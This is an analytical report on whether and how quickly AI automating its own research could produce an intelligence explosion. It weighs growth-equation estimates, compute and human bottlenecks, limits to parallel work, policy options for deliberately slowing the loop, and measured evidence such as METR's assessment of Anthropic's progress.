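| 1.5-fold | 20.5 months | 78 months | 146 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 34 months | 65 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 29 months | 54 months |
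| 6.3-fold (Chan and colleagues' example) | 4.5 months | 17 months | 32 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 14 months | 26 months |

The results range from just over a year to about twelve years, even though they all assume an r of 1.39. The true range is wider, because slower improvement would also lower the estimate of r. If research effort has been tripling every year, a 1.5-fold yearly improvement implies an r of about 0.4, while a tenfold improvement implies 2.1. With an r of 0.4, progress would fade without ever becoming ten times as fast.

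### Davidson's model of 2023

The calculations so far begin when AI does all the research. Davidson's 2023 model covers the years before that, when AI does only part of the work. It is built around *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible. He then simulated how quickly developers could close this gap with better algorithms, better chips and more spending. As effective compute grows in the simulation, AI does more of the work of improving software and chips, so progress speeds up long before automation is complete.

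If people did all the research, a simple calculation gave eight years to go from 20% to 100%, and a more careful one with additional bottlenecks gave twelve. Including AI's help reduced this to five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, which brought the median to about four years, mainly because the gap can't be very large if human-level AI is easy to train. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduced the median to about three years. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5.

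In most of the runs that took less than a year, the gap was small and the developer had so far trained on only a small share of the world's chips, so it could cross much of the gap just by using more of them.

Davidson also considered takeoff in Bostrom's sense, from human-level AI to superintelligence, and guessed that it would take less than a year. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

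Davidson acknowledged several weaknesses in the model. It assumes that enough compute could have produced human-level AI with 2020 methods, so better algorithms only reduce the amount required. It also leaves out data, delays in training and deploying AI, and some kinds of sudden progress. To allow for these omissions, he widened the range in his own forecast, giving a 10% chance that the passage takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

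The estimated gap of 10,000 is based on weak evidence and strongly affects the result. In the simple calculation without AI's help, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so a gap ten times as large adds roughly two years. Actual growth has been faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts it at more than 30-fold a year, including improvements after the first stage of training. At that pace, developers would cross the gap in about 2.7 years even if AI never sped up its own development. But much of this growth comes from larger training runs, which can't keep growing so fast once they use a large share of the world's chips.

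### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They multiply r by the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI and by the extra capability that comes from better software. If the result is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, the last two quantities multiply to 1, so only r matters. Before full automation, the product of those two can be much smaller.

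Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has typically raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must then increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic at least 15% more productive at research.

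They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so by this estimate the loop has a little under 60% of the required strength. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain.

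Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Research also needs compute as well as labour, so making engineers more productive increases total research effort by a smaller proportion. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the first few points added almost nothing, the latest ones must have added more than 9% each.

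A different value of r could reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r unless software progress had sped up just as much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

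The acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. The loop requires AI to get better only at improving software, a kind of work where programs can check many of the results. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI would improve much faster at such work, including much of mathematics and programming, than at other tasks. AI research could then accelerate for some time before AI far surpassed people at most tasks, as takeoff requires.

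### The sceptics' estimates

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He charts the loop's strength with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that less than a doubling would be enough. If the two estimates differ only in how much AI helps researchers, Naam's would imply that each point on the index makes researchers 1.5% to 3% more productive. Over 16 points, that compounds to about 30% to 60%, compared with the 300% that Anthropic's engineers reported.

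Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. If failures were independent, the models would finish a project of 20 such tasks unaided only about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that research was still far from fully automated in mid-2026, which helps explain why the loop is weak. It is less useful for predicting how strong the loop would be after full automation.

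In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents working in parallel mainly help AI solve many problems sooner. They help it much less to solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

His argument implies a low λ, but a low λ doesn't necessarily mean a low r. If human researchers have the same difficulty working in parallel, the historical estimates of r already reflect it. A low λ then comes with a low β, and progress still accelerates, but more slowly. But if copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ falls when AI takes over the research, while β stays the same. If β is 0.505 and λ falls from 0.70 to 0.40, r falls from 1.39 to 0.79 and progress fades.

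According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at research spending and find that AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fit an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

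In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0. They do so even in Chan and colleagues' main example, where progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months. Progress can therefore either speed up or fade as ideas get harder to find. To show that it would fade, one would have to show that β is larger than λ.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, concludes that software progress is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation. It adds that even if software alone is not enough, AI could cause an intelligence explosion by also improving chips and chip production.

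### How far software could improve

Every task requires a minimum amount of compute, so r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

Some parts of the software are already near their limits. For example, if a program uses 50% of a chip's peak capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also show how one slow part can limit the overall gain. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training overall becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and it can't improve much more until AI also improves the other stage. AI progress might therefore come in spurts.

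The human brain gives a rough estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a very uncertain figure, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in its first 20 years. Consider a model that uses 600 billion operations to produce a token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, so training the model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or roughly 60 times the brain's total. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain might therefore be about 60 times as efficient as today's. The actual limit could be much higher, because nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible way to learn.

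In the growth equation, the limit on software quality also determines how fast progress can get. The table assumes that progress follows the equation until software reaches that limit. Actual progress would probably slow earlier, so its speeds are upper bounds for each case.

| Possible improvement in software | Highest speed, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Time to reach it | Highest speed, λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 | Time to reach it |
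|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 times today's | 11 months | 1.6 times today's | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 4.9 times | 15 months | 2.2 times | 20 months |
| 1,000-fold | 15 times | 18 months | 3.8 times | 26 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 219 times | 19 months | 15 times | 33 months |

Software has to become about 370 times as good for progress to be ten times as fast with the higher values of λ and β, and about 130,000 times as good with the lower ones. A limit of 1,000 would allow the tenfold speed-up with the higher values but not with the lower ones, although r is the same in both cases. With a limit of 60, the software gains would run out in less than two years in either case, and further progress would require more or better chips.

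## Finding the steps that set the pace

In its simple form, the growth equation treats research labour as the only input to software progress. A real developer also needs chips to test ideas on, time to train each new model, and people for the work that AI can't yet do. It may also choose to slow down. Adding AI workers doesn't remove these limits, and the tightest of them sets the pace of the loop. A lack of data and slow chip production can also slow the loop.

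### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

Suppose a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its supply of chips for experiments stays the same. The extra workers can choose experiments more carefully or design smaller ones, but it is unclear how much that would help. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much the hundredfold increase in workers would add if labour and compute had equal weight.

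| σ | How well labour replaces compute | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Easily | 35 times as much |
| 1 | Moderately | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2 times |
| 0 | Not at all | No increase |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. At 0.5, even an unlimited workforce could only double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 data points, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies shift strongly towards an input when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this basis σ is 2.58, so AI workers could largely make up for missing chips.

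The second calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra workers add nothing without extra experiments.

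These answers lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is 2.58, the outcome depends on r, as before. If σ is near zero, a software-only intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and if they did, a fixed team of human researchers could set one off too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem either, because it benefits the experiments and the largest models in the same proportion, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same.

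The data are too weak to settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. Still, accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. A developer could learn more by giving some research teams extra chips and others extra AI workers, then comparing what they discover.

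### Software gains that appear only at large scale

Near-full-size experiments matter most if small ones give misleading results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still gave less than a hundredfold gain.

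Much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. For example, the transformer's advantage over an older design called the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold in the experiments as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that advantage to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. Better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it trains on also brings larger gains at larger scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total improvement in the team's reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. That total is 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, but might be only 20-fold in a run of 10¹⁶ operations.

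In a software-only explosion, training runs can't keep growing, so the transformer's advantage would stop growing too. A new design of the same kind would still bring a gain, but only as much as that fixed scale allows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how easily this could mislead a forecaster. They consider a series of models that share one design and differ only in training compute. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

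The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out everything after 2023, including most training in reasoning.

Small experiments sometimes reveal what will happen at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, by comparing how quickly each design improved as they added compute. But small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, and later researchers found that it was wrong, partly because the models behind it were too small. If AI became much better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, it could get around the shortage of chips for experiments. A developer that can trust tests at a thousandth of full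 size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation also treats progress as continuous, but an AI has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord works out what changes when progress comes in rounds, each with its own generation time. Capability can then reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the total gain grows without limit. Even huge gains in each round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

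Suppose that every round doubles capability and the first takes three months.

| Length of each round | Capability after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 10% shorter than the one before | 4 times | 16 times | 33,000 times |
| Half as long as the one before, but at least half a month | 16 times | 66,000 times | 1 trillion times |
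| Half as long as the one before, with no minimum | Infinite | | |

The second row also reaches infinity, but only after 30 months. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a series like the last row in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years.

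Ord thinks rounds are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily short. He expects their length to fall towards some minimum, so growth would speed up for a while, continue at a high but steady percentage rate and eventually level off. This only weakly supports a slow takeoff, because capability in the third row still grows 66,000-fold within a year, even though it never reaches infinity.

The length of takeoff therefore depends on how long each round lasts and how much the AI gains from it. If takeoff requires a thousandfold improvement and rounds always last three months, finishing within a year requires a 5.6-fold gain in each of four rounds. Over five years, 1.4-fold gains are enough. A takeoff lasting days is too short for even one such round, so the AI would have to improve without a full training run.

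A leading model's training run can take three months or more, and AI has so far found few ways to shorten it. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%, which is less than a day in a 90-day run. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could repeat a 90-day run in nine days, but the new model would be no better than the old one. Training a better model would take longer than nine days.

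Chan and colleagues suggest that further training of the same model could also avoid long training runs. An AI can also redesign its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. Ord doubts that this could improve the AI much while the underlying model stays the same, because each quick loop covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

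### Work that stays at human speed

A project may also have to wait for people. Let s be the share of its original duration that goes to work AI can't speed up, and suppose that AI does everything else k times as fast. A project that used to take one year now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific progress.

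| AI's speed on the rest of the work | Speed-up if 10% stays at human speed | Speed-up if 1% stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

When 10% of the work stays at human speed, raising the AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed makes the work as a whole only slightly faster. Reducing that share to 1% helps much more.

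AI did 26% of Anthropic's research with only broad supervision, but that is the wrong number to put into this formula, because AI also sped up the other 74%, which people still directed. If that 74% had stayed at human speed, AI could have produced at most a 1.35-fold speed-up, well below METR's estimate of 1.9.

The rule also assumes that nothing can replace the human work. A team short of expert reviewers might instead run many automatic checks, which are less reliable but much quicker. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with another elasticity, which measures how easily research tasks can replace one another. Even a modest ability to replace human work raises the limit on research effort greatly. At an elasticity of zero, unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most 1/s. At 0.61, the value he uses, the limit is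 about 370 times if people do 10% of the tasks, and about 134,000 times if they do 1%.

In this model, AI research can keep accelerating without ever becoming fully automated, provided that two kinds of progress are fast enough. AI must take over the remaining human tasks, because otherwise those tasks hold up the research. It must also become able to run on less compute, because otherwise the developer has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, and acceleration continues if both are above 1. His estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based largely on METR's time horizons. His estimate for reducing the compute AI needs is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

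An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In 80% of them, the cost of running AI is a tighter limit than the work left to people. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% would be too high if compute for either one holds research back.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly conclude that human bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in the economy as a whole if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In one of their examples, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth goes to infinity within six years. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* adds that automating 13% of tasks in every sector could make growth explosive, though near that threshold the explosion might take many decades.

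Both of those figures leave out bottlenecks, because they rest on a formula in which enough extra work on some tasks can always make up for slow work on others. By that formula, making 13% of tasks a million times as productive multiplies total output by six. If nothing could replace the other 87%, the gain would be at most 15%. The 13% threshold is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which people remain essential to most work.

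### Limits to working in parallel

Even when AI does all the work, adding more copies may not finish it sooner. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test several improvements one after another.

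The growth equation leaves this out, because it assumes that going from a billion AI workers to two billion speeds up research by the same proportion as going from ten people to twenty. Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, though that number rises with better ways of dividing up research and combining the results, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that a fast-growing workforce would take on the most easily divided tasks first, so each later addition would help less.

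We can add Trammell's limit to the growth equation, using the lower pair of exponents from before (λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505). Without the limit, each doubling of software quality doubles the useful workforce, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 32 months. If each doubling instead makes the useful workforce only 1.8 times as large, the same speed-up takes 67 months. By then the software would have to be more than 100 billion times as good, so it would probably reach its physical limits first. At about 1.65 times, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and below that it slows down. So a small difference in how well AIs work together can decide whether takeoff accelerates.

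AIs have some advantages over people in working together, such as sharing code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can collaborate. But copies of one model share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Developers could make the copies more varied by training them differently.

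*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new designs for AI come from insights that build on one another, so adding agents doesn't produce them any sooner, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast could do a year of such work in a few days. Current models are much slower. At the earlier estimate of three to seven days' work every 24 hours, they would take 33 to 77 days to do a working year of 230 days.

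Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided among many agents. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination. Because the problem and the period stay the same, researchers could distinguish poor coordination from ideas getting harder to find.

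### Slowing down on purpose

Developers and governments could also decide to limit the loop. In 2026 Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at leading AI companies, urged policymakers to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research. They suggested, for example, that companies might have to meet safety requirements before continuing, or keep capability gains within a set limit over a given period.

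Companies use their new models internally first, so a model that the public never sees can still help build its successor. Delaying a model's release costs the company sales, which may leave it with less money for chips, but the company can still use the model to develop the next one. To slow that development, a company or government would have to restrict work inside the company by limiting how many AI workers do AI research, how much compute they use for experiments, or how soon the next training run may begin.

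A compulsory pause between rounds would lengthen fast takeoffs by a larger proportion than slow ones. If takeoff needs ten rounds and regulators require a two-month review between rounds, the reviews add 18 months. Takeoff then takes 48 months instead of 30 if each round lasts three months, and 23 months instead of five if each lasts half a month.

Ord also lists monthly speed limits on capability gains as an option. A speed limit depends on an agreed measure of capability, which doesn't exist. The length of a round is easier to observe, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report it, especially for their main training runs.

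Competition makes any slowdown hard to sustain, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement, and working with data centre operators so that they can pause particular AI research jobs. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

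A badly designed slowdown could make takeoff faster later. Christiano gives the example of people who keep AI out of AI research and then change their minds. If developers kept buying chips in the meantime, they would have a much larger automated workforce when they began using AI for research.

### Signs that a limit is setting the pace

| Limit | Effect on takeoff if it binds | What one would observe |
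|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Slow, over years, as progress waits for new chips | Extra AI workers find hardly any more improvements unless they also get more chips |
| Software gains that need large scale | Slow, over years, once training runs stop growing | Efficiency improves much more slowly in training runs of a fixed size than in the largest ones |
| Length of each round | Rules out a takeoff of days, but not one of a year | New models keep arriving about three months apart, although the research for each takes far less time |
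| Tasks left to people | Probably years if people's share stays near 10%, possibly months if it falls quickly | Finished AI work waits for people, and faster AI doesn't bring the next model sooner |
| Limits to parallel research | Years instead of months, with little or no acceleration | Larger groups of agents get no further on the same problem, even with enough chips |
| Deliberate slowing | Slow while every leading developer takes part, possibly fast afterwards | Developers leave capable models or available chips out of AI research, and progress slows at all of them |

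## Checking the estimate against measured progress and forecasts

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, models should be improving faster than before. Anyone can check this for released models, but a developer may use its newest models internally for months before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of improvement from inside a developer.

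### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes and internal survey results. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to their models.

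The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It dated each unreleased model by when most employees could first use it. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's chart and gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, so the earlier slope must have been about 15.

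This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes the newest models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The team had expected that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a large acceleration hard without a notable increase in something else. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas with AI.

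METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, and everything else alone to about 1.2 times. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves about how much is due to AI. AI helps mostly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself, but concluded that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training without people, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

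METR also looked for limits that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also applies to a company that is still adding chips quickly, so we can't infer from it whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

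Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the possible limits. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it also means a company may be less willing to publish its evidence for a fast takeoff as that evidence gets stronger.

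### How much the doubling could be wrong

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Brinsa explains that changing the assumption about difficulty gives the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Overall, the team judges that progress is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

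METR says the estimated doubling may be too high because AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

Some months earlier, Anthropic's own figures for how much AI had sped up its research were close to a factor of two. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that the speedup had not yet reached two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Someone who read only the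 public version could have thought the speedup was much smaller.

The shape of the increase is also uncertain. In dprkay's alternative fit, scores jump once, with Claude Mythos, and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecast of future growth shouldn't include that one-time jump. If this fit is right, Anthropic would now take a little over six years to make the progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace, compared with a little over five years if the speedup is 1.9 times.

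A more serious objection is that AI's help may not have caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Each company seems to have sped up once, and Anthropic may have learned to do large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

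This could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. OpenAI had already sped up by the earlier period, so including its models makes the later increase look smaller. METR partly agrees about the timing, since it attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI. It disagrees about October 2026, but the evidence that would show when one cause replaced the other isn't public.

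A better training method gives a higher but steady pace until developers exhaust its gains, while help from AI should keep raising the pace as the AI improves. If Anthropic's pace rises well above twice the old one, a late switch to reasoning training can no longer fully explain the increase.

### Other tests of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration without using any company's private data. The researchers took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A more flexible curve nearly always matches past data better, so they fitted each curve to the earlier data and judged it by how well it predicted the next six months. They then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

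Three of the measures had accelerated since 2023: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest, gave the best prediction. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the researchers could not say precisely how fast ability was growing.

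The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write a working machine learning program without outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on such restricted conditions, which may explain the result. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's results support nostalgebraist's account of 2024. They also show that progress can accelerate without AI improving itself, because AI agents could do little research when reasoning models arrived. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar acceleration. METR originally found that the length of software tasks a model could complete doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, which is at least tenfold growth a year.

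Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, because customers pay for work they find useful. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. However, he attributes the acceleration to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

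For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Progress in the best benchmark scores can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

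Google's experience has differed from Anthropic's. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal measure of capability was still rising at its usual rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes. At the end of November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, as calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains.

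Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace, so the help can be important without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report. AI can write most of a company's code long before it can run the company's research. In OpenAI's records, which Naam used to argue that the loop is weak, models failed about one in seven tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

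### Measures that overstate the speed of research

AI companies often report how much more code their staff produce. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its research has become, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on his analysis considers an extreme case in which researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work that code can't replace. Even if writing code became instant, they could only move their coding time to the other work, so they would finish twice as many projects and need twice as much code.

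If code output instead rises eightfold, there must be another explanation, such as people writing programs that were previously not worth the effort or using extra code to replace some of their other work. If code and other work mattered equally and could replace each other moderately well, eight times as much code would make research about 2.8 times as productive. The figure would be lower if much of the new code were unnecessary.

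People's impressions of their own speed are even less reliable. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks, from fixing bugs to adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Most used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

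Those models are now very old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps today. It is still useful for checking how well developers judge their own speed. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. They overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI for its next trial. It described the problem in February 2026. By then, developers expected AI to help them so much that those who used it most were probably missing from the data. Lower pay, down from $150 to $50 an hour, likely made the problem worse. The results leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable.

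Missing tasks can distort such a trial in the same way as missing people. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take two hours each and the other five would take nine hours each, so AI would save 45% of the total time. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, researchers see only the other five and measure a saving of 10%. Trials of this kind therefore now tend to understate how much AI helps, although surveys tend to overstate it.

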